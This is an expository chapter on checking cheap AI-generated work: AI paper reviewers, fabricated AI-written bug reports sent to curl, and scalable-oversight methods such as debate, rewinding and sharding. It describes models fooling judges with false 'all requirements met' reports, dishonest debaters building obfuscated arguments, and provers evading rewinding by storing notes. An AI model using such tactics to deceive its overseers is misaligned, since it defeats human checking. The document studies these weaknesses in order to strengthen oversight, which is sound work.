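Averaging reviewers' judgments helps with the disagreements that NeurIPS found between its two committees, to the extent that they come from individual taste and luck. A larger committee would make more repeatable decisions, but it would also reject some sound papers more consistently.

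### A taste for machine-written papers

Li and colleagues found that an AI reviewer preferred machine-written papers to human-written ones, a bias that could help fabricated papers get accepted if other AI reviewers share it. They took 100 human-written ICLR papers on ten topics and had their system write papers from the same keywords. A reviewing system based on DeepSeek-R1 then scored both sets. In comparisons within a topic, the machine-written papers won 66% of the time and the human-written ones 26%, even though the machine-written papers' results were predicted rather than measured. Human reviewers didn't share this preference.

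Li and colleagues attribute the preference partly to style, because the reviewing system favoured the concise prose and varied vocabulary that language models tend to produce. The system also kept giving low scores to some human-written papers that discussed risks or fairness, even after several revisions, though human reviewers considered those papers valuable.

The same system had looked reasonable in an earlier test on human-written papers. On 50 accepted and 50 rejected ICLR submissions, it predicted the decision correctly 73.7% of the time, and its scores correlated at 0.50 with those of human reviewers. A conference that relied on this test would have no warning of the system's results on machine-written papers. As with software tests, a reviewer's error rates on papers from one source may not hold for papers from another.

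### Where AI reviews have helped

AI feedback can still improve papers and reviews. In Li and colleagues' experiment, both AI and human judges found that revisions based on the AI reviews improved the papers. Li and colleagues also cite a randomised study of 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which AI feedback to reviewers made the reviews clearer and easier to act on.

For its 2026 meeting, AAAI had an AI system write a review of every paper in full review, which took less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred these reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and suggestions about the research. The system also found more scientific weaknesses in a set of test papers than a simpler AI reviewer did.

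These results are encouraging, but most of them measure whether people liked a review or found it useful. A review can be clear and helpful and still recommend accepting a fabricated paper. The test on known weaknesses is more relevant to journals because it at least measures whether the reviewer finds a paper's flaws.

NeurIPS has designed a randomised experiment for its 2026 reviews. For each paper, a participating reviewer works without AI, with an AI model and little guidance, or with the model and more structured guidance. Random assignment should separate the effect of AI help from differences between reviewers who choose it and those who don't. To estimate τ and f, though, the organisers would also need some papers whose flaws they already know.

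### When the paper is about AI safety

Errors that get past reviewers matter more when people rely on the research to keep AI systems safe. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2025 that if AI systems do safety research, wrong but convincing work would pass review. If the AI is better at writing persuasive papers than at solving the problem, and reviewers can't tell which papers are wrong, people will build on mistakes.

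Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argued the same year that evaluation can be improved. The disagreement is partly about how much safety research can be checked against evidence. Other researchers can test a claim that a training method makes today's models lie less often by repeating the experiment or trying the method on another model. A claim that the method will still work on systems far more capable than any that exist is much harder to test, and reviewers have little to go on except the argument for it.

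Reviewers could practise on papers with deliberate flaws, much as the CriticGPT team trained its critic on planted bugs. This would also measure how often reviewers accept wrong papers. To show with 95% confidence that they accept fewer than 1%, they would have to catch the flaw in every one of about 300 papers. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than the mistakes an AI system makes by itself.

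Kirgis and colleagues tried a more intensive kind of review. They gave an AI agent the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade its output. These researchers had spent months on the same questions, and the agent couldn't look up their findings. One question, from a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and can be controlled. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles the data it was built for.

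The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. It did all the engineering without human help, except that the researchers fixed one software bug. The authors nonetheless rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1. In the second paper, the agent tried a few ways of using the model's internal workings, found that they failed, and concluded that no such approach would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

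This differs from the failure Wentworth describes, because the papers didn't convince anyone. Both reviewers complained about unclear writing, and both papers broke the conference's page limit. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented results. It had started with ambitious claims and dropped them when its experiments failed, usually too soon and based on small tests. A repeat of one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

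The results show that experts with deep knowledge of a question can reject weak AI work with confidence, but not that ordinary reviewers would catch better-written mistakes. The experts also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Their reviews took days, so there were only two papers. A conference with 20,000 submissions can't review that way.

Blind review avoids some of these biases, but some of its results have been more favorable to AI systems. Kirgis and colleagues note that one of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at an ICLR 2025 workshop. They also note Intology's report that ACL, a major language-processing conference, accepted a paper by its system Zochi. A developer can submit many such papers cheaply and mention only the successes, so an acceptance is weak evidence of how often the system does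 good work.

The agent also consulted AI reviewers while it worked. One was a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including one about the leap that Nguyen criticised, but listed them among many minor ones. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

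Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether the AI reviewer is a good judge or rejects everything, because it rejected two papers and neither deserved to pass. Giving the same reviewer the original authors' own papers would be a first step toward finding out.

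## Security reports to the curl project

In 2025, the maintainers of a program called curl spent much of their time checking reports of bugs that didn't exist. Maintainers can usually find out whether a reported bug exists by reading the code or running it, whereas reviewers often can't establish whether a research paper is right, but somebody still has to spend the time.

curl transfers data over the internet. It is free, and so many products include it that its developers estimate thirty billion installations. Its source code is open, so anyone can search it for *vulnerabilities*, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. From 2019, people who reported vulnerabilities through a website called HackerOne could earn a reward, or bounty. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, has published figures on these reports for years. They are one maintainer's figures about his own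 queue, but many of the reports behind them are public.

### How many reports were right

In about the first five years of the bounty, a report arrived roughly every four days. Stenberg counted 415 reports in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, including 64 confirmed vulnerabilities and 77 that mostly described ordinary bugs. The table compares that period with later ones, using Stenberg's figures and those in *Nödrop*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen.

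| Period | One report every | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2024 | 4 days | 15% | 19% |
| 2025 | 50 hours | below 5% | no figure |
| April 2026 | 24 hours | 15–16% | about 30% |

The fall in the share of real reports in 2025 coincided with a wave of careless machine-written material, commonly called "AI slop". In July, Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of the year's reports were slop and about 5% were real vulnerabilities. The slop he could recognize explains only a little of the fall, because excluding it raises the share of real vulnerabilities only from 5% to about 6%. He suspected that many of the other senders had also been misled by AI and were hiding its use better. Earlier researchers may also have already found most of the easy bugs.

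Three or four of the security team's seven members worked on each report for half an hour to three hours each, so one report took 1.5 to 12 person-hours. If 15% of reports are real, the team works 10 to 80 person-hours for each vulnerability found. If 5% are real, it works 30 to 240. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, and a single bad report could take up all of that time.

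### A buffer overflow that wasn't there

On December 28, 2023, a HackerOne user reported a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than fits in the memory set aside for it, which can let an attacker take control. The report was detailed and in good English, and it included a proposed fix. The sender had a decent reputation score. Stenberg thought the report looked better than the average first report.

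Nineteen minutes after acknowledging the report, Stenberg had read the relevant code three times without finding the claimed overflow, so he asked where exactly it happened. The sender's answers contained more invented details. After several more questions, Stenberg concluded that there was no overflow and closed the report that afternoon. He couldn't prove that an AI had written the answers, though they showed several signs of it.

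Stenberg had dealt with worthless reports before, but they had been easy to spot. This one took most of a day to settle because it was well written. Some later reports also included false evidence. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), his slides for a talk in October 2026, shows one in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session that supposedly recorded it were all made up.

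### Bans, and then no bounty

In May 2025, Stenberg announced that anyone reporting a vulnerability to curl would have to say whether they had used AI, and that the project would immediately ban anyone who sent slop. He added that it had not yet seen a valid security report made with AI help, according to the text Willison (2025) reproduced.

The bans did not reduce the volume. Reports arrived about twice a week in the first half of 2025 but averaged more than three a week over the whole year, so the pace must have risen to nearly five a week in the second half. HackerOne also lowered the reputation scores of people who sent bad reports, but they could open new accounts.

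curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. It had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, explains. The project also left HackerOne for GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and kept its threat to ban and publicly ridicule people who sent slop. It returned to HackerOne in March because GitHub's reporting system wasn't good enough.

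By April, slop was no longer a problem, but Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that the number of reports had doubled from its 2025 level. This makes it hard to credit the end of the bounty for the improvement, since ending it should have led to fewer reports. In comments quoted in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg mainly credited better AI tools. Maintainers of other projects, including many that don't use HackerOne, had seen the same change. Ending the bounty may still have driven away some of the worst senders, but the tools improved at about the same time, so the two effects can't be separated.

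### Real bugs found with AI

People were also using AI to find real bugs in curl while the slop was at its worst. In autumn 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible problems he had found with AI-assisted tools. Willison, in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, found 49 completed code changes that credited the list. By October 17, the team had worked through 809 possible issues from two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, and had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, according to Stenberg's (2025) weekly email, *Daniel's week*.

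About 85% of those findings led to nothing, yet Stenberg called Rogers's list "truly awesome". The team probably found it easier to dismiss items on a list of possible problems than to refute a long report from someone who insisted they had found a critical vulnerability. The people behind the two tools also kept working with the project.

Later AI tools raised the share of useful reports. In 2026, about 43% of vulnerability reports described an ordinary bug (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*), and another 15–16% described a vulnerability. Well over half therefore described a real problem, compared with about a third before 2024. By mid-November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as in the almost seven years of its bounty. Aisle's engineers had found 35 over the previous year or so, more than any other group or person.

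The tools were still poor at distinguishing vulnerabilities from other bugs. In May 2026, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl with it and sent the project five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl up 2026 summary* that after several hours of work, the team agreed that only one was a vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described limitations that curl had already documented.

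### Too many correct reports

After confirming a report, the maintainers have to write a fix, find out which versions have the flaw and publish an advisory. By late May 2026, reports were arriving more than once a day, four to five times as often as in 2024. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

The project responded by refusing all vulnerability reports in July, except those from customers with paid support contracts. The break gave the maintainers some rest, but the reports resumed afterwards. According to *Daniel's week* of October 9, 2026, 24 vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, a record for curl.

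Later that month, about ten reports a day arrived over a weekend and the days that followed. The project then decided to have people report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly from October 26, as *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026, explains. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws but lets outsiders help assess and fix them. It adds hours to the attention budget but doesn't reduce the number of reports. The project also limited each contributor to two proposed code changes at a time, because AI-assisted changes were increasing and some were poor.

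The public reports attracted new contributors, though Stenberg now spends more time reviewing their work. The team received only eight new vulnerability reports in the third week of November and confirmed none of them, according to *Daniel's week* of November 21, 2026. One quiet week is too little evidence to judge the policy, and by early December Stenberg again described the number of reports as quite large. The team also postponed a new batch of 25 findings from Anthropic until after its December release, according to *Daniel's week* of December 5, 2026.

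### Does cheap generation have to overwhelm reviewers?

Checking reports can cost far more than producing them. Stenberg's slides quote an estimate by Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, if an engineer spent half an hour on each.

Curl's experience doesn't show that reviewers will always be overwhelmed by wrong answers when answers are easy to generate. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that the number of reports those projects received stayed flat or fell slightly in 2025. People could have used the same AI tools to write reports for those projects, and Stenberg doesn't know why curl suffered more. In 2026, the share of curl's reports that described real vulnerabilities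 recovered, even though reports were still easy to generate.

However, the case supports the weaker claim that easily generated output can use up reviewers' time even when most of it is useful. The curl project can't reject more reports to keep up, as a conference can with submissions, because ignoring a real vulnerability leaves its users exposed.

### Making bad reports cost something

The proposed remedies change what a sender can expect to gain. For a sender who only wants money, the expected gain from a report is

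$$vR - (1-v)D - c$$

where v is the chance that curl accepts it, R is the reward, D is a deposit that the sender loses if curl rejects it, and c is the cost of preparing it. curl's average payment was about $1,150 per vulnerability. Without a deposit, a report with a 5% chance of acceptance was therefore worth about $57, far more than it cost to ask an AI for one.

Removing the bounty deters people who send such reports only for money, but not people who sincerely believe they are helping. It also shuts out skilled researchers who need the income. Security companies have kept reporting bugs to curl without a bounty, but they can benefit from the publicity, and nobody knows how many independent researchers have stopped looking.

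A deposit would have to be about $60 to cancel out that $57. The one-dollar fee that some of Stenberg's readers suggested would hardly matter to someone after the reward. If curl charged $60 without paying a reward, a volunteer with a 15% chance of being right would lose an average of $51 per report. A deposit also shuts out people who can't pay, including employees whose companies won't approve the expense. Stenberg rejected the idea partly for this reason and partly because international payments and refunds would create more work.

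Screening reports by the sender's record puts little burden on honest people who already have one. But the WebSocket report came from someone with a decent record, and banned senders can return under new names. If curl accepted reports only from people with good records, it would shut out newcomers, including those who have found real vulnerabilities.

### Requiring a working reproduction

A project can also require a *reproducer*, a script or test program that triggers the reported fault. This raises c, the effort of preparing a report, and it is a grounded check if the maintainers run the reproducer themselves. A description of a crash is not enough because it can be invented, as the debugging session was.

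Suppose curl receives 100 reports, 5 of which describe real vulnerabilities, and three people spend an hour on each report. That takes 300 hours, or 60 per vulnerability. Now suppose the project requires each report to include a script that reproduces the bug, and a maintainer needs five minutes to run each script on an isolated machine. If the scripts for all 5 real reports and 10 of the others pass, the team spends about 8 hours running scripts and 45 hours reviewing the 15 remaining reports. The total falls to 53 hours, or about 11 per vulnerability. If a script takes four hours to write, the senders of those 15 reports spend a total of 60 hours writing them. The other 85 senders either discover that their bug doesn't exist or waste only five minutes of a maintainer's time.

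AI has since made reproducers much easier to write. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that they used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's work but now take "a prompt or two". They are therefore less useful as a deterrent, but they still work as a check, because an imaginary crash won't happen when someone runs the reproducer.

Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) gives an example of how many possible bugs a sender can filter out before reporting them. OpenAI searched the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and found 2,300 possible bugs, of which it reproduced 1,700. At three hours per report, leaving out the other 600 would save the kernel's maintainers 1,800 hours. The run cost about $1.2 million, including the creation of 948 working exploits, which are programs that use a bug to gain full control of a computer.

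A reproducer shows that a program misbehaves, but not that an attacker could benefit. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 reports of claimed vulnerabilities, all with reproducers. The team confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and 3 as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The team had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which probably lowered the number it confirmed. With reports like these, the rule in the example would save almost no work, because nearly every report would pass.

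Requiring a working exploit would filter out more of the ordinary bugs. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher reported a high-severity flaw in curl with a complete environment for reproducing it, and the team confirmed it within hours. But writing an exploit is harder than triggering a crash, so this rule would exclude more people with real findings. A user who saw curl crash once and doesn't know why may be unable to write even an ordinary reproducer. Some real flaws also depend on timing. Hackaday described a Linux bug that occurs only when one processor core frees a piece of memory while another is still reading it. A reproducer for such a flaw may fail on the maintainer's machine even though the report is correct.

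## Debate, and arguments whose error nobody can find

A maintainer can check a bug report by running its reproducer, but a long argument about physics, law or the safety of a plan often has no such test, and the person judging it may not understand the subject well enough to check it alone. Methods for supervising AI systems in this situation are called *scalable oversight*. One of the best known is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides which wins. Developers train both systems to win. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues describe as an empirical question.

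### One disputed step

A debate about prime numbers shows how the method is meant to work. The dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. To defend this, the debater has to split the range in half and give counts that add up to nine, say five primes up to 10 and four above it. The second count is right, so the honest debater disputes the first. The dishonest debater splits that range too, claiming three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. Now the judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10, where 7 is the only prime.

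Each round halves the disputed range, so ten rounds are enough to get from a thousand steps to one. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. By contrast, a judge who only checks one system's answer can settle problems in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to look at very little of the debate, because the number of places to check grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

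When a committee votes, each member judges the whole argument, and one that reads well can fool most of them. Debate adds an opponent who leads the judge to the weakest step. That step may be small enough for the judge to assess correctly, even if the whole argument is not.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the few pixels two debaters chose to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't alter them, and Irving and colleagues note that debate only works if the revealed evidence can't be a lie.

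### People debating physics

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the AI systems, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but confusing problems. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Both debaters understood the problem, but one had to defend a wrong answer. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

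Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions or pretend not to understand them. The team therefore introduced fixed rounds, each about one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. In one debate, the dishonest debater made two claims true by using "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one and the ice plus its air bubble in the other.

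The team addressed this with *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no information about which claim is now in dispute, so it can't adjust its definitions to fit. Developers can save such a copy of an AI system, but for people the team had to use approximations, such as going back to an earlier round and replaying the debate.

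A worse problem came up next, when Elizabeth Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure and speed of a fluid, to argue that water squirts farther from one pipe. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but as the honest debater she couldn't say where.

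### A thousand steps with one mistake

In their December 2020 report *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, so they know the argument contains an error, but neither knows where. The argument is also so long that checking a few steps is unlikely to reveal the error.

They give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false statement F. The debater picks a statement A that both sides think is about 50% likely to be true, then claims that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Together, these two claims imply F. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because logicians count an "if" statement with a false condition as true. So exactly one of the claims is false, and an opponent who is unsure about A can't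 tell which. The debater can then split each claim in two with a slightly more elaborate version of the same trick. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

Random checks rarely find a single false step in a long argument. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 20 at random finds it 2% of the time. An honest opponent who can't locate the error does no better, because the opponent is also guessing which steps to check. The table shows how much easier it is to find an error when the argument contains more of them.

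| False steps in 1,000 | Chance that 20 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 950 |
| 10 | 18% | 258 |
| 50 | 65% | 57 |
| 100 | 88% | 29 |

A committee would hardly help. If nine judges each check their own 20 random steps of the argument with one error, the chance that at least one finds the error is 17%. If they decide by majority vote, at least five of them have to find it, which happens less than once in a million debates.

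If the judge distrusted every long argument whose opponent insists that it contains an error somewhere, a dishonest opponent could discredit a correct argument by making the same claim. Twenty checks are certain to find no error in a correct argument and 98% likely to find none in the obfuscated one, so a clean result barely helps the judge tell the two apart.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this symmetry with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime, although nobody has published its factors. The honest debater says that a standard test shows the number isn't prime, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one is false could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular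 argument would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it.

Their physics arguments are harder to dismiss. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and they give three examples. The correct arguments they began writing out for comparison were also long and fragile. Two already had about 30 claims each when less than half written, and the honest side could often win only if the judge was at least 99% confident in a single claim. The honest debater may well suspect the false argument, but often from experience with similar problems, which is hard to convey to a layperson in a debate. Still, these are worked examples by a small team, and Barnes said in the discussion below the report that they had not systematically tested whether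 other experts could find the errors.

The earlier PSPACE theorem still holds, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the error. Since real debaters can't always find it, Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can essentially trust only claims that the debaters have enough computing power to verify in full.

### A bound that holds for every strategy

A measured f is only an average, which isn't enough when the system being checked can choose its arguments. Suppose a checker accepts 20 of 1,000 false claims in a test, all 20 of the same kind. Its f is 2%, but a generator that learns to make only claims of that kind will get every one accepted.

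Computer scientists have a stricter requirement for such cases. They call the system that tries to convince the verifier the *prover*. A checking procedure is *sound* with error δ if

$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts } x] \le \delta$$

for every false claim x and every strategy the prover could use. *Completeness* is the matching requirement for true claims, namely that an honest prover can get them accepted with high probability. Soundness therefore limits f, and completeness keeps τ high.

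*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies this to a person who questions an AI system about its answer. Zhang and colleagues note that AI judges agree well with people on average but favour answers for their position, length or authorship, and the system being questioned could exploit these biases. Their method therefore counts a passed check as evidence only if there is a known upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes, however the system responds.

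One example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. An organiser who checks one of its J requirements at random will catch a faulty schedule with a probability of at least 1/J, whatever the AI system says about it. This guarantee is weak. With 50 requirements and a single conflict, the organiser would need 149 independent random checks to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5%, while checking each requirement once would take 50 checks and be certain to find it.

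Some mathematical results have a much better check. Freivalds' check tests whether a large table of numbers C is the product of two others, A and B. The verifier picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies B by it, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C multiplied by the original column. This catches a wrong product at least half the time, even if only one entry is wrong, so ten independent checks reduce the chance of accepting one to less than 0.1%.

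Zhang and colleagues also account for human error. If the AI system answers adequately and the person checks correctly in 95% of rounds, a true claim is guaranteed at least a 77% chance of acceptance after five rounds, but only 36% after twenty. More checks therefore reduce acceptance of both false and true claims. Zhang and colleagues tested a related method only with AI models in the role of the person, so the human error rates that the guarantees depend on remain unmeasured. In these simulations, answers that the checking model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

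### Writing out the whole argument

The first main reply to obfuscated arguments is to forbid them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the prover to write out the entire argument in steps a person could check. A second AI system reads all of it and points to one step as wrong. The human judge checks only that step.

This works because a machine can read a thousand steps with little computation. The dishonest debater can no longer stop at a claim such as "RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X", because no person could check it directly. Writing out the necessary divisions would take longer than anyone has, so the debater cannot begin the argument.

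Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side always has a winning strategy that takes little more work than the original computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the number of human judgements needed stays constant however long the argument is.

Human judgements are rarely that consistent, so a second theorem allows for variation. In one example, an AI system reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and has to leave out those with clearly flawed methods. When it drops a study, it states the probability that a person would call the study flawed, say 75%. If the opponent disputes this figure, a group of raters judges the study, and the AI system loses if the share who call it flawed is too far from 75%.

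A true claim then wins at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result brings these figures as close to 100% and 0% as one likes. Condorcet's theorem applies here because the 60% holds in each repetition whatever the dishonest side does, whereas committee members can all fall for the same error.

The number of human ratings the theorem calls for is constant, but it can still be large. The theorem requires that small changes in people's judgements have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If a change of one percentage point in every judgement can shift the probability of the final answer by K points, the number of ratings grows with K². For K = 1, the constants in the published procedure work out at about 20 million ratings for one disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose those constants to make the proof work, and a practical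 version could surely use far fewer ratings.

The proof also assumes that the AI systems can predict human judgements very accurately, and that these judgements define what is correct. If people reliably misjudge a certain kind of step, the debate will reliably reach the wrong result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can tolerate such errors. An expert AI system may also have correct answers that no argument of manageable length can support in steps a layperson could check.

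### Making the critic give probabilities

Even when a full argument exists, it can be very long. For a large change to a computer program, the AI system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to debates that examine only one branch of the argument, but changes what the opponent has to do.

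The prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones. The opponent, Bob, estimates how likely each of them is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then has to pick an estimate she considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If neither of them can find an error, Bob wins.

In the argument with 1,000 steps and one unknown error, Bob can give each step a 99.9% chance of being true, exactly as an informed observer would. Alice doesn't know which step is false either, so she can't show that his doubts are misplaced, and she loses. In the older version of debate, Bob lost because he couldn't find the error.

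Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with not much more computing power than Alice, can always find estimates that she can't tell from the truth. An honest Bob therefore wins on average against false arguments, including obfuscated ones. This is weaker than a result that holds for each false claim separately. The proof shows that a good Bob exists for any given Alice, but we don't yet know how reliably training would produce one.

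Some correct arguments lose too. If all 1,000 steps are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, Bob can again give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. Those estimates are off by only a tenth of a percentage point, but together they put the conclusion in doubt. To win, Alice needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small changes in the probabilities. Code with many overlapping tests can meet this condition because one unreliable test doesn't matter much, but a long mathematical proof usually can't, at least in this form.

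The guarantee against false arguments doesn't depend on stability. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the procedure rejects it, which worsens τ but not f. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable where human judgements are imprecise anyway, and they may be right. But it means the method can't settle questions whose answers depend on a long chain of reasoning.

An earlier version of the paper contained a hidden error in its definition of stability, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected it, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

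### Rewinding the prover

Debate needs one of the two systems to argue for the truth, which may not happen if both are copies of the same untrustworthy model. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) therefore uses a single, completely untrusted prover, but the verifier has to do considerably more work than in a debate. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces that work by using people's control over the machine on which an AI model runs.

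When a detective questions one suspect about ten details, the suspect can adapt each answer to the earlier questions. Resetting an AI model prevents this. The verifier has the prover work out its complete answer, saves the model's state, and asks about one detail. It then restores the saved state and asks about another. The model can't adapt its second answer to the first question, because the restored state doesn't contain that question.

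The complete answer contains two kinds of steps. Some are pure calculation, which the prover encodes with an error-correcting code that spreads the information about each step over the whole message. A single wrong calculation then changes a large share of the message, so the verifier can detect it with a few questions. The other steps report outside information, such as a human judgement or a database entry. No code can reveal whether that information is correct, so the verifier picks some of these steps at random and looks them up.

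The main assumption is that the conclusion is *robust*, meaning that it would stay the same if up to a certain share ε of these outside answers were changed. A false conclusion then requires more than that share of false answers, so the number of random lookups needed to find one grows only with 1/ε. With ε = 5%, 59 lookups find a false answer at least 95% of the time. If a single false judgement in a thousand can overturn the conclusion, as in the first row of the table, sampling is again no use.

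Guan and colleagues prove that, when a conclusion is robust, an honest prover always succeeds and a cheating prover succeeds at most a third of the time, even with unlimited computing power. If the verifier runs the procedure five times and rejects the claim if any run fails, the cheating prover's chance of success falls to at most about 0.4%.

They also tested the method on artificial computations that consult a digit classifier between 256 and 67 million times. The verifier needed a median of about 76 lookups to bring the chance of a false acceptance below one in a trillion. By the arithmetic above, so few lookups are enough only if the result would stay the same with roughly 30% of the answers wrong, and it isn't obvious that this is often true of real questions. Verifying the largest computations took an eighth as long as running them in full, but for computations with fewer than about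 seven million consultations, verification was slower than running them.

The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset. An AI agent with access to files or the internet would have to answer without that access.

### Dividing the checklist

An error can also survive in a long piece of work because the judge never checks that part. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) studies AI judges that must decide whether a submission meets dozens of separate requirements. *Sharding* means dividing the requirements among several runs of the same model, each of which sees the whole submission but judges only a few requirements.

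Akinwande and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge an attempt to replicate a research paper against 116 requirements. They measured its agreement with human experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A single run scored 0.60, and dividing the requirements among separate runs raised the score to 0.79. Giving the single run as much computing as all the separate runs combined made no difference to its score.

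A second model then tried to fool the judge. It left the submission unchanged but wrote eight reports claiming that the submission met every requirement, and used the one that the judge rated highest. On one replication attempt, this raised the share of unmet requirements that the undivided judge accepted from 8% to 30%. With sharding, the judge accepted 4% under the same attack. The average improvement from sharding over four submissions was smaller, at nine percentage points.

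This is encouraging, especially since the attack uses the kind of selection that produces convincing errors elsewhere. But the results are averages measured against one type of attack, and there is no proof of soundness. Sharding made little difference when the judge could check each item by reading a small part of the work. It also doesn't stop a report that persuades the judge on each requirement separately, though Akinwande and colleagues found that adding debate within the groups helped against this.

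For an obfuscated argument, sharding would ensure that some judge reads each step, but the judge who reads the false step may not recognise it as false. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Debate against a single adviser

None of these theorems shows how well people or current models judge ordinary debates. Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions.

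The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes one such experiment, which used members of New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a story that the judge hadn't, and they could show the judge verified quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% of the time after consultancies, while guessing would give 50% in either case. Zhang and colleagues cite this experiment and two 2024 studies, which included work with AI judges and also found judges less accurate after consultancies than after debates. In the human consultancies, many of the judges' errors happened because the adviser hid the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

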